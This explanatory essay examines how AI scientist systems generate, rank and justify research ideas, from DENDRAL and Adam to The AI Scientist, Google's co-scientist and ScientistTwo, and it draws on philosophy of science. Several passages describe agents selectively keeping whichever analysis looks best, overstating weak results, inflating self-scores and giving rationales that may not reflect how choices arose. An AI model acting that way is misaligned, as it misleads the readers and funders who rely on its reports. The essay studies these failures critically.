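# Transparency and Justification of Research Ideas Generated by AI Scientist Systems

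## What an AI scientist system is

An AI scientist system is software, built on a large language model, that carries out several stages of research with little or no human help. Given a broad topic, it proposes a question, plans and runs experiments, interprets the results and writes a paper. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places such systems near the top of a scale of autonomy. Expert tools, such as a model that predicts a property of a molecule, are at the bottom, because a scientist has to decide what to apply them to, run them and interpret their output. Assistants that carry out part of a study towards a goal set by a person are higher up. A full AI scientist system also forms the hypothesis, leaving people to choose the general direction and check the results.

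That last step is why transparency and justification have become a separate subject. A scientist who proposes an experiment can expect colleagues to ask why, and the answer usually helps them decide whether it deserves funding. An AI scientist system can also give any number of fluent reasons, but it is uncertain whether those reasons had much to do with how the idea arose, and how much weight a funder or reader should give them.

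### The parts of a system

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on a very large body of text sets the weights so that the program predicts the next piece of text from what came before. It writes sentences, computer code or a plan for an experiment by repeating this prediction. The trained model on its own is called the base model. It only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to search a database or run an experiment.

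That software is called the scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) describes it as a loop. The scaffold formats a prompt for the base model, passes any tool request to the relevant tool (such as web search or code execution), adds the tool's output to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. A base model inside a scaffold is an agent, and an AI scientist system may consist of one agent or several with different jobs.

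The division between scaffold and base model matters for transparency because people can read a scaffold's code and prompts but can't read a model's weights in the same way. Ríos-García and colleagues put three base models into two scaffolds and ran them more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In their statistical model of what predicted success, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. The readable part of these agents therefore seems to have had little to do with how well they performed, although the study compared only two scaffolds, both of common types, and their similarity may partly explain the small figure.

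A system also leaves a run record, a stored log of its prompts, outputs, tool calls, code and results, including the results it discarded. Records vary in how much they hold. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a fairly full one. The agent must commit each plan to the record before it runs the experiments that use the plan. It logs every human input, every call to another model with its cost, and every claim with the evidence for it. It also supplies a single command that regenerates the paper's numbers and figures without any AI. Most run records also contain a stated rationale, the reasons the system wrote down for an idea or a choice. The record establishes that the system wrote those reasons, but it does not establish their faithfulness, the degree to which they report what actually produced the choice.

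### From idea to paper

To illustrate the stages, suppose that a bicycle-hire company asks a system to find something worth knowing about daily demand, using public data. The base model writes a dozen candidate ideas, and the scaffold looks up related papers for each. One idea remains, which is that rain on one day reduces hires the next, even if the next day is dry. The stated rationale is that commuters who switched to the bus take a day to switch back. Under the plan, the agent will fit two forecasting models to three years of data from three cities and compare their errors on a fourth year that it has set aside. The models are identical except that one also receives the previous day's rainfall.

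The agent then writes the code. The first version crashes because one city logs its hires in a different time zone, so the agent reads the error message and fixes the script. It runs the experiment five times per city with different random starting values. Including yesterday's rainfall reduces the forecasting error by 4% in one city and makes no difference in the other two. The agent might write up this mixed result, or it might try rainfall over the past three days, then the past week, and keep whatever looks best. A reader of the finished paper could not easily tell which the agent had done. The agent drafts the paper with charts and citations, an LLM judge (a language model that scores research) fills in a review form, and the agent revises the draft.

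Real systems follow much the same steps but have more components. The best known is The AI Scientist, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system builds an archive of ideas, dropping those too close to published work. One version then starts from code supplied by people, while the other writes its own code and runs a tree search, trying many variants of an experiment and carrying the best one into the next stage. The system fills in a conference template section by section, and an automated reviewer combines five reviews into a verdict. The reviewer does more in Fujimura's system, where a model from a different company reruns the study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

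By late 2026 such systems could produce complete papers at roughly the standard of a conference workshop, which has a lower bar than the conference itself. Yamada and colleagues picked three papers from a larger output and submitted them to a machine-learning workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team judged that none would have met the bar for the main conference. In October 2026, Fujimura tested an off-the-shelf coding agent without selecting among its outputs. In each of five consecutive runs, the agent chose its own question, ran experiments on a laptop, and produced a revised paper. AI reviewers, who read only the papers, rated all five at or near workshop level. The paper discloses that Fujimura decided to count the first run, a pilot, after seeing three of the later results. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since *AI for Auto-Research*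 (2026), a survey of the field, lists the 2024 version of The AI Scientist at $15 a paper. These results come from systems working from broad instructions, and they are a poor guide to what the same base models can do when a specialist chooses the problem and helps steer the work.

### DENDRAL and Adam

Programs that form scientific hypotheses are about sixty years old, and people could read the reasoning of the early ones. DENDRAL began at Stanford University in 1965, when the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a scientific problem for studying induction and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested one from chemistry. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. From these fragments, the chemist has to infer a molecule that would produce them.

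*DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective by the program's makers, describes the program's three steps. A planner applied rules the team had drawn from expert chemists, each of the form "if the spectrum has peaks at these masses, the molecule contains this group of atoms". A generator then listed every structure the available atoms could form within those constraints, each exactly once, and the team had a mathematical proof that the method missed none. A tester used further rules about how molecules fragment to predict a spectrum for each candidate, and ranked the candidates by how well the predicted spectrum matched the measured one.

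In one session that Lindsay and colleagues reproduce, the unknown compound has the formula C₁₂H₁₄O. The chemist adds constraints from other evidence, for instance that one ring has five members and carries a double-bonded oxygen, and that there are no methyl groups. The program returns 47 structures. It excludes candidates only "for reasons explicitly stated in the constraints", as its makers put it, so a chemist whose preferred structure is missing knows that one of the constraints must have excluded it and can find out which.

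Chemists could read DENDRAL's rules and constraints. Its developers expected the programs to keep a trace of their reasoning, but they provided no interactive explanations and admitted that a fact as simple as carbon's four bonds was spread across so many subprograms that isolating it would have been nearly impossible. Ríos-García and colleagues present DENDRAL as a system that showed its reasoning at every step, which is a little more than its developers claimed.

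Adam, a "robot scientist" that researchers at Aberystwyth University commissioned at the end of 2005, also had a laboratory. It studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must contain certain enzymes, because the reactions they drive take place there, but had not found the genes that encode them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains how Adam looked for those genes. Its software held a model of yeast metabolism in formal logic. For each enzyme, it looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and recorded each match as a hypothesis, a logical statement pairing one gene with one class of enzyme. From the hypothesis and the model, it deduced that a yeast strain without that gene should respond differently when a particular compound is in its food.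 Robot arms prepared the cultures, instruments measured the growth, and statistical software compared the strains. Of the 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes that Adam tested this way, it confirmed 12.

The record of the investigation was as explicit as the reasoning. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) translated the whole investigation into logic, as 9,312 units of research nested ten levels deep. A reader can trace the general aim down to an individual gene, compound and repetition of a growth test.

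Much of this transparency was lost when language models replaced explicit rules. DENDRAL and Adam execute the rules as written, so anyone can delete a rule and see what changes. A base model contains no such list of rules. It generates ideas from statistical regularities in its training text, and it generates explanations of those ideas in the same way. This makes the process opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow its steps well enough to assess them. Language models also lack DENDRAL's guarantee of completeness. When a model lists twelve ideas, nobody can work out which others it might have offered, or why it did not.

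Language models widened the range of subjects these systems could cover. Encoding DENDRAL's chemistry took thousands of hours of expert labour, and the US National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research* records that after more than a decade the program could still analyse only certain groups of compounds. Its hypotheses were all arrangements of atoms, while Adam's were pairings of genes with enzymes and the predictions that followed from them. Fujimura's agent worked from plain English instructions that named no field or topic. Across its five runs it wrote 77 candidate questions in nine areas of social concern, and no one had to write rules for those areas first. Sparkes and colleagues had conceded that their robots fell short of human innovation, and thought that richer background knowledge would help. Language models supplied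 that knowledge, but in a form that nobody can read through.

### Inspection, pursuit and belief

Three questions about an AI scientist system are easy to confuse: whether an outsider can inspect the process, whether there is good reason to test the idea, and whether there is good reason to believe the result. Either a transparent or an opaque system can produce sound or unsound results.

One of Adam's 20 hypotheses, that the yeast gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, is a counterexample to the first supposition. Anyone could read how the software had reached this hypothesis, and the gene's similarity to known genes was a reasonable basis for an experiment. Adam ran growth tests with 11 compounds, and the results fitted the hypothesis. But the gene turned out to encode part of a protein kinase, a type of enzyme that helps regulate metabolism, and this could explain the same growth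 pattern. Adam's model of yeast left out control by kinases, so its software did not evaluate this alternative. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as an error, although they allow that the gene may have both functions. The readable logic helped them identify exactly what the model lacked, but only after knowledge from outside the model had revealed the problem.

For the opposite case, suppose that in the bicycle project the company has deleted the run record and nobody can discover why the base model came up with yesterday's rain. A statistician abroad reads the paper, names thirty new cities in advance, writes new code and finds the same effect in nearly all of them. Readers now have good reason to believe the result, even though nobody knows how the model arrived at it. Philosophers of science would distinguish the discovery, which remains obscure, from the justification, which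 is clear. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". Even if they are right, the statistician's finding is still justified, because its support comes from a second process that people can check.

A study can also be pointless even when its result is certain. Fujimura's instructions require the agent to revise or discard any question whose answer follows from definitions, a fault that appeared repeatedly during the system's development. For example, a study of whether a city's total hires rise when hires rise in every district would pass any inspection and reach a true conclusion, but it would not be worth funding. An idea also doesn't have to be probable to deserve a test. Eight of Adam's 20 hypotheses went unconfirmed, but they came from the same method as the other twelve, and before the robot grew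 the yeast there was as much reason to test them.

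## How the systems generate and rank research ideas

A language model can write research ideas much faster than anyone can test them, so an AI scientist system has to rank its ideas before it has results for any of them. The AI Scientist began by having the same model propose and score each idea. Google's AI co-scientist runs a tournament that compares pairs of ideas in simulated debates. The published descriptions of both procedures are detailed and include the wording of many prompts. But the rankings depend mostly on the base model's preferences, which nobody has documented.

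### The AI Scientist's first version

In the 2024 version of *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the user first supplies a template, a short working program that trains a small model and plots the results. One template trains a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise step by step. Its training data are four simple patterns of points, one of them shaped like a dinosaur. The user also writes one or two seed ideas, such as changing how many examples the program trains on at a time. The system may then explore any direction that it can pursue by editing this program, without other data.

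Yamada and colleagues later published the prompts. The model's first instruction is to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". It then receives the template's code and a list of every idea so far, with a request for the next one. It replies first in free text, where it discusses its motivation, sketches a plan and argues that the idea differs from the earlier ones. A structured record follows, containing a name, a title, an outline of the experiment and three scores.

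The free text is the earliest form of the stated rationale. Because the model writes it before the structured record, the rationale may well shape the details of the idea, but it is not necessarily a faithful account of where the idea came from.

The system adds each idea to an archive, which it includes in the prompt for the next idea. Lu and colleagues borrowed this method from evolutionary computation, in which a program varies its current solutions and builds on the best ones. Here the language model produces the variations. The archive can also include review scores from finished papers, to show the model which ideas worked. In practice, the team generated all the ideas first to save time and money, so the prompt for the fiftieth idea contained the previous ideas but not their results. Lu and colleagues saw no drop in the papers' average score, which suggests that the review scores would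 have added little as feedback, at least by the standards of the automated reviewer that gave them.

The model has up to three rounds to reflect on and revise an idea. It then checks for novelty by sending up to ten queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and reading the abstracts of the top ten results for each. It is instructed to be a harsh critic, and to declare the idea novel if it has searched sufficiently and found no paper that overlaps with it significantly. An unoriginal idea can therefore pass if the search misses the relevant papers. In the diffusion experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged 49 of its 51 ideas novel, while Llama 3.1 judged 31 of its 51 novel. Claude may have had more original ideas, or it may have applied a looser standard. Lu and colleagues caution that the figures are hard to compare because each model assessed only its own ideas. An outsider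 can repeat the queries, but what counts as a significant overlap depends on the base model.

As the model proposes each idea, it rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The instructions call for cautious and realistic ratings but don't define what a 5 or an 8 means, so readers have no rubric for checking the scores. The scores also seem to have had little effect on what the system tested. The published counts go from all ideas to novel ideas to completed experiments, with no step that removes low-scoring ideas.

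One of these ideas, which Lu and colleagues present in full, was to split the noise-removing part of the diffusion model into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and the other for local detail. The local branch would receive an enlarged version of the input. The language model gave the idea 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty, and Lu and colleagues comment that language models tend to overrate ideas. The automated reviewer later recommended rejecting the paper, but its recommendation was based on the finished work, not on the idea alone.

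The stated rationale was weaker than the idea itself. The new design reduced the error on the dinosaur pattern by 12.8%, but because of a mistake in the code, the local branch never received the enlarged input, so the proposed mechanism did not produce the improvement. Lu and colleagues suspected that the network had come to resemble a mixture of experts, a common design in which separate sub-networks handle different cases, and they thought the paper's explanation needed more rigorous investigation. The automated reviewer only partly identified the paper's real faults, and Lu and colleagues, who had published on diffusion models themselves, note that finding them took some knowledge of the field.

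### The template-free version

The version that Yamada and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026 starts from a theme instead of a program. For their workshop experiment, the theme was the workshop's description of its subject, the limitations of deep learning. The model is told to write something like an exciting grant proposal that starts from a simple question and that an academic laboratory could afford to carry out. It still receives its earlier proposals and must write one that differs from them.

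The model now searches the literature while forming the idea. It must search at least once before finalising a proposal, and it can revise the proposal in each round of reflection based on what it has found. The final record is longer than in 2024 and includes a hypothesis, an abstract, a section on related work, and lists of experiments and risks, but it has no fields for scores.

One proposal concerned compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as people do when they understand a new sentence. The model proposed adding a penalty during training whenever a network's internal representations strayed from an expected structure. In the related-work section, it cited one paper and wrote that "limited research" had tried building such a penalty into training. A reader can look up the paper, but the claim about limited research is harder to check because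 the proposal doesn't list the searches behind it. The model listed as a risk that the right structure might be difficult to define for complex subjects. The proposal aimed for significant improvements, but the resulting paper is subtitled "Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization".

Without scores, proposals have to be selected some other way. In the workshop experiment, the team filtered the outputs at each stage and chose its three papers for their fit with the workshop's topic, the correctness of their code and their formatting. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but among others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but the three papers are evidence of what the system and its human selectors can do together, and much weaker evidence of what a typical idea from the system is like.

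Once an idea has gone forward, the system uses the tree search to rank different ways of carrying it out. It stores each attempt as a node in the tree, with its code, plan, error messages, measurements and charts, along with comments from other models. A language model decides which working attempts to develop further, considering the measurements, the course of training and the quality of the charts. The search has four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove or change one component at a time. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses a single attempt to carry into the next. Unlike the earlier self-scores, these judgements draw on experimental results. A language model also helps determine which results count, because it sets the measures of success just after the idea stage.

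Yamada and colleagues publish the log of one such search. The idea was to stop image classifiers from relying on the wrong cue, such as a handwritten digit's colour instead of its shape, by penalising sensitivity to colour during training. The summary of the first stage covers three attempts, whose accuracies were 70%, 95% and 96% on the combination of digit and colour that each handled worst. Someone who saw only one attempt would have formed a very different impression of the idea depending on which one it was. The model's commentary was a poor guide here, as it described the 70% as a significant improvement.

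After tuning, the method beat ordinary training by about one percentage point on coloured digits but did slightly worse on coloured pictures of clothing. In the third stage the system altered the method, so the version it finally tested differed slightly from the one it had proposed. The log records all of this, and without it a reader could not tell how much of the final result to credit to the original idea.

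### The agents of Google's AI co-scientist

The co-scientist produces hypotheses and plans for testing them, and people run the experiments. A scientist begins by writing a research goal, which can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system turns this goal into a list of criteria and constraints, such as whether the hypotheses must be new and what the laboratory can do. A Supervisor agent then divides the work among the other agents. All the agents run on the same base model, which in 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.0. The agent that writes a hypothesis and the agent that reviews it therefore have different instructions but the same training, and may well miss the same problems.

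The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for relevant articles, summarises them, and looks for ideas that build on them. It can also simulate a debate among experts, playing all the parts itself, and write down the hypothesis that emerges. Another technique is to look for testable intermediate assumptions and combine them into a complete hypothesis.

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first discards obviously flawed hypotheses without consulting sources, then reviews the rest using a literature search. In a more thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions, checks each one separately, and considers whether any false assumption is essential to the hypothesis or could be repaired. It may also simulate the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, in words, to see where it might fail. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this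 simulation assumes language models have an internal model of the world good enough to predict scientific phenomena.

The literature search seems to matter a good deal. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) examined each component's contribution and found that giving the Reflection agent search tools prevented the system from making up hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible.

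Hypotheses that pass review enter the tournament, which the Ranking agent runs. The Evolution agent tries to improve the leading ones by combining, simplifying or extending them, or by filling gaps in their reasoning. Each new version enters the tournament separately and never overwrites the original, so a bad revision can't damage a good hypothesis.

A Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and writes a summary of recurring faults, which the system adds to the other agents' prompts for the next round. Gottweis and colleagues use the example of a search for a drug against ALS, a disease of the nervous system. If 90% of reviews mention that a candidate may not reach the brain from the bloodstream, the summary should ensure that all later reviews cover this. The base model's weights don't change, so everything the system learns from one round to the next is in ordinary text that a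 person with access to its memory could read.

Throughout the process, scientists can revise the goal, review hypotheses, restrict the literature the system uses, or enter their own hypotheses in the tournament. At the end they receive an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses and decide which to test. For example, when the goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, experts selected candidates from the suggestions for experiments on cancer cells. Some of the drugs inhibited the cells, but the novelty of the co-scientist's successful hypotheses is disputed.

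### The Elo tournament

The Ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time. For top-ranked hypotheses, it writes a multi-turn debate about their novelty, correctness and testability before choosing a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single-turn comparison, which takes less computation. The agent converts wins and losses into ratings using the Elo system used in chess. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200.

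The Elo system predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings. If hypothesis A has the rating R_A and hypothesis B has the rating R_B, the expected score of A is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so in a match without draws the expected score is A's predicted chance of winning. Suppose that in the bicycle project, the hypothesis about yesterday's rain, rated 1300, is compared with a hypothesis about school holidays, rated 1200. The exponent is (1200 − 1300)/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so the rain hypothesis should win about 64% of the time.

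After the match, both ratings change according to how far the result differed from the prediction:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is the actual score, and K is a constant that limits how much a single match can change a rating. With K set to 32, a common value in chess, the rain hypothesis gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points, if it wins, and rises to 1311.5. The holiday hypothesis loses the same amount and falls to 1188.5. If the rain hypothesis loses, it drops by 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, to 1279.5. An upset changes the ratings more than an expected win does because it is stronger evidence that the ratings were wrong.

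However, they were wrong only as predictions of what the judge would prefer. The only new information in each update is S_A, a language model's verdict. Over many matches between the same hypotheses, the ratings settle at values that reflect how often the model prefers each one, so a 100-point lead means that the model prefers the higher-rated hypothesis about 64% of the time. All of these matches could take place without anyone opening the bicycle company's three years of data. Published findings can influence a verdict because the agents consult the literature, but the rating includes no results from experiments designed to test the hypothesis.

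A rating also depends on which matches took place. The Ranking agent prioritises new and highly ranked hypotheses, and tends to pair similar ones. A rating close to 1200 may therefore reflect average results or just a small number of matches. Gottweis and colleagues (2026) found that comparing hypotheses through debates improved the ranking and reduced positional bias, the tendency of a language model to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The record of a debate shows which arguments the model wrote before its verdict, but not whether those arguments produced the verdict, which is again a question of faithfulness.

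Some evidence suggests that the ratings track quality. Gottweis and colleagues gave the system questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and treated each one as a research goal. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is a fair test of the judge on questions with known answers, but it is weaker evidence about open research questions, where a hypothesis can be well argued and consistent with the literature and still be false.

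For open questions, the team mostly had to rely on the ratings. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses produced later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses were eventually rated higher than the experts' own best guesses. But the system revises its hypotheses using feedback about what wins debates, so ratings would rise even if the hypotheses were only getting better at winning them. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the rating may favour qualities that scientists don't value or that have little to do with accuracy. When experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 of those 15 goals, they slightly preferred the co-scientist's outputs, which had an average rank of 2.36, where no preference would give 2.5.

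The tournament can still be useful. A laboratory that can afford to test only five drugs has to choose them from a list of hundreds, and a judge that is right somewhat more often than chance could save it months of work. A high rating is a reason to look at a hypothesis sooner, and how strong a reason depends on how accurate the judge has been on similar questions.

### Who sets the question

In both systems a person chooses the research subject, although The AI Scientist has more freedom within it. Two other early systems also start from human material. Agent Laboratory carries out a research idea supplied by its user, while ResearchAgent starts from a published paper and proposes a problem, a method and an experiment that build on it.

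ScientistTwo, a Google system that appeared in September 2026, also starts from published papers but goes on to run experiments. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 problems from papers at leading machine-learning conferences, along with the papers' datasets and measures of success. One agent lists the limitations of the best existing method, and another checks whether the list is complete enough to guide improvements. The system then proposes ideas for overcoming these limitations, scores each idea for novelty, and ranks them from most to least novel.

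Up to this point the procedure resembles that of The AI Scientist, in which a model also scores untested ideas. In ScientistTwo, however, the score only determines which ideas the system tries first. The system reruns the published method on part of the data, tries its own idea on the same part, and drops the idea if it does clearly worse. It adjusts promising ideas over a limited number of rounds, then uses the full data to test those that consistently beat the published method. The system then uses the successes and failures to write new ideas, which it tests alongside the next most novel ones from the original list. A less original idea can therefore end up as the subject of the paper if more novel ones fail early.

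Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of the 107 cases. Many of the winning ideas came from the early rounds, and most of the later ones were revisions based on previous results. ScientistTwo thus used experiments for some of what the co-scientist does through debate. This is possible because a machine-learning experiment can run on a computer without human help, whereas testing a drug on cancer cells requires a laboratory and staff. A language model still compares the successful ideas' results on the full data and chooses which idea to write up.

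ScientistTwo works on a problem taken from an existing paper. The paper's introduction, which anyone can read, gives reasons why the problem is worth solving, and the reviewers who accepted the paper thought it was. Fujimura's agent chooses its own question, so the reasons for thinking that the question matters come only from the base model that proposed it.

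## Whether the origin of an idea matters to its justification

Nobody can say exactly why a base model proposed one research question and not another. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science would have said that this doesn't matter, because how an idea arises has no bearing on whether it is true. Some philosophers now apply this view to AI. They argue that an opaque system may suggest any idea, as long as scientists confirm it by other means. This argument is persuasive when the system only makes suggestions, but an AI scientist system also tests its ideas and writes up the results.

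### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, observed that people's actual thinking is vague and skips steps that a complete argument would need. He left the study of actual thinking to psychology and proposed that the theory of knowledge study a "rational reconstruction" of it, which includes every step of the argument in order. A mathematician's published proof comes close to this, and it may look nothing like the way the mathematician found the theorem. Reichenbach called finding a result the context of discovery and presenting the reasoning for it the context of justification.

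Karl Popper separated the two contexts more sharply. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he wrote that how an idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". That analysis concerns whether a statement is testable and whether it follows from or contradicts other statements. Developing a theory and assessing it are different tasks, but they don't have to be successive stages, and a scientist may do both on the same afternoon.

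The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Twenty-five years later, he told a congress that the idea had come to him while he was half asleep by the fire. In the translation Rocke gives in *It Began with a Daydream*, Kekulé saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes until one of them seized its own tail. Sutton notes in *Chemistry World* that some historians find the story unconvincing. But even if Kekulé invented the story, the case for the benzene ring is just as strong, because it rests on how benzene behaves in experiments.

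### The case for restricting opaque AI

Mizrahi (2025), in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, turns the distinction into a guideline for using AI in science. One premise is that an idea's origin rarely, if ever, guarantees that the idea is true or false. Assuming that it does is the genetic fallacy. The textbook example is rejecting relativity because Einstein was Jewish, and Mizrahi cites a suggestion that Reichenbach, then in exile from Germany, partly had such prejudice in mind. The guideline is therefore that scientists shouldn't accept or dismiss an idea on the grounds that it came from an AI system.

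The other premise is that scientists must justify claims by methods that their colleagues can examine. Nobody can examine an opaque model's workings, so Mizrahi infers that such a model can't test or confirm anything. The main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Mizrahi concludes that until AI becomes explainable, scientists should use opaque systems to generate ideas and established, transparent methods to confirm them.

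Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, had already made the related argument that a model's opacity need not weaken a finding as long as the model's output is not itself the finding. In one of his two examples, mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were connected to their algebraic properties, but couldn't say how. They trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection seemed likely. They then measured which geometric properties mattered most to the network's accuracy, and three stood out.

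From these three the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it related to the signature. They found knots that broke the first version of the conjecture, revised it, and proved the following theorem:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of a knot K, c is a constant, and vol(K) and inj(K) are two more geometric measurements. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so a mathematician can check it without knowing how the network worked or how accurate it was. This matters because the network's success had also encouraged the first conjecture, which was false.

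### What an opaque system can contribute to a test

Mizrahi's guideline would keep opaque models out of testing altogether, which seems too strict. Suppose the base model in the bicycle project writes the script that compares the two forecasts. Nobody can trace how the model produced the code, but a statistician can read every line and rerun it on the same data. The reasons for believing the result are then the script and the data, which people can examine. But if a conclusion rests on an LLM judge's verdict that the evidence is strong, people have nothing comparable to examine, and Mizrahi's objection applies.

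Human thinking is opaque too, yet scientists accept one another's explanations. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that they do so because people have reputations to lose, the scientific community can punish misconduct, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions. An AI agent has no reputation and fears no punishment, and its answers may not reflect what it did. Mo proposes to compensate for this with detailed records that the software keeps automatically as the agent works.

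This account explains well why a colleague's word is some evidence for a claim, but it also undermines the idea that only transparent processes can justify one. A scientist's reputation gives other people a reason to think the scientist is usually right, even though it doesn't make the scientist's brain any easier to read. People could in principle have the same kind of reason to think an opaque machine is usually right.

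### When one system proposes and tests

The chemists who tested Kekulé's ring structure for benzene had no part in the dream that suggested it to him, whereas in an AI scientist system the same base model may propose the hypothesis, design the experiment and interpret the results. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), an article about scientific judgement, rejects a division of labour in which AI makes the discoveries and researchers justify them afterwards, because AI now contributes to every step from forming an idea to testing it.

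Where a hypothesis came from is still logically separate from whether a result supports it, but the test is no longer independent of the idea. If the model in the bicycle project relies on a wrong assumption about how commuters behave when it proposes the rain hypothesis, it may well rely on the same assumption when it chooses which days to compare.

Testing can also reshape the idea. If the agent tries several periods of rainfall and keeps whichever fits best, it has taken part of its hypothesis from the results, so those results can't count as an independent test of it. Mo cites an evaluation of two open-source systems in which such faults were easy to miss when reading only the finished paper.

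Reichenbach's own idea of justification was more public than this. Richardson argues in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that Reichenbach saw justification as a communal process in which people could check claims against the world and check one another. A system that reviews its own work hasn't taken part in such a process, although its paper may give other people what they need to begin one. The statistician who looked for the rain effect in thirty new cities began such a process. With a similar aim, Mo proposes letting agents explore freely but making human review stricter when someone intends to assert a claim.

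### When the origin is evidence

An idea's origin can make it more or less likely to be true. Mizrahi is right that it doesn't guarantee the idea's truth, but hardly any evidence does. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, states that the origin of a belief is irrelevant to its truth provided that the believer has an independent justification. Without one, the origin may be most of the available evidence. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a forum essay, gives the example of a chess computer. People trust its moves because they understand how the program searches for them, even though they can't check the search themselves.

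According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton both thought that a good method for arriving at a claim also helped to establish it. The robot Adam's hypotheses had this kind of support, because the gene similarity that suggested each hypothesis was also a reason to think it might be true. A base model's ideas seldom come with a reason known to have produced them, but other facts about their origin can affect how much a result is worth.

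One reason an idea's origin can matter to its justification is the track record of the system that produced it. Suppose two systems each propose a hypothesis, and both hypotheses pass a test that detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Half of the first system's past ideas turned out to be true, but only one in twenty of the second's did. Out of 1,000 ideas like the first system's, 400 of the 500 true ones would pass, along with 25 of the 500 false ones, so an idea that passes has a 94% chance of being true. Out of 1,000 ideas like the second system's, 40 of the 50 true ones would pass, along with about 48 of the 950 false ones, so the chance is only 46%. A reader should probably believe the first hypothesis but not yet the second, even though the test and the result are the same.

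The model's training data also matters. If it included a published analysis of hires in the same three cities, the rain hypothesis may repeat that analysis. Testing the hypothesis on the same records would then add almost no evidence, even though it would seem to confirm a prediction. Even the fourth year of data, which the agent set aside, would not provide a fresh test if that analysis had covered it.

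The number of discarded ideas matters too. If an agent tests 30 false hypotheses, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A reader who sees only one that passed, and assumes no others were tested, will think the chance of getting such a result by luck was 5%.

Mizrahi replies that if an idea's origin is relevant to its truth, scientists should assess the origin as part of the justification. This preserves the distinction but makes the guideline much more complicated. Mizrahi says that the process of generating ideas can be opaque without causing any problems. But readers now need to know what the model was trained on, how many ideas the system tried, and how its earlier ideas turned out, though not how the model's weights produced the idea. Strong independent evidence reduces this need. Once the rain effect has appeared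 in nearly all of thirty new cities, it hardly matters how many ideas the agent threw away.

### Whether reliability is enough

If a track record can count as evidence, perhaps a good enough one could justify a claim without any further test. This is roughly what follows from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood how vision works. On this view, the reliability of a well-tested AI scientist system could justify its claims, even if no one could explain how it produced them.

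Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment. They write that scientists would still want to understand how it reached its predictions. But a scientist who knew the oracle's record would surely be justified in believing its next prediction. Mizrahi complains that no underlying theory explains AlphaFold's predictions. This is a gap in scientific understanding, but it is not in itself a reason to doubt that a predicted structure is correct.

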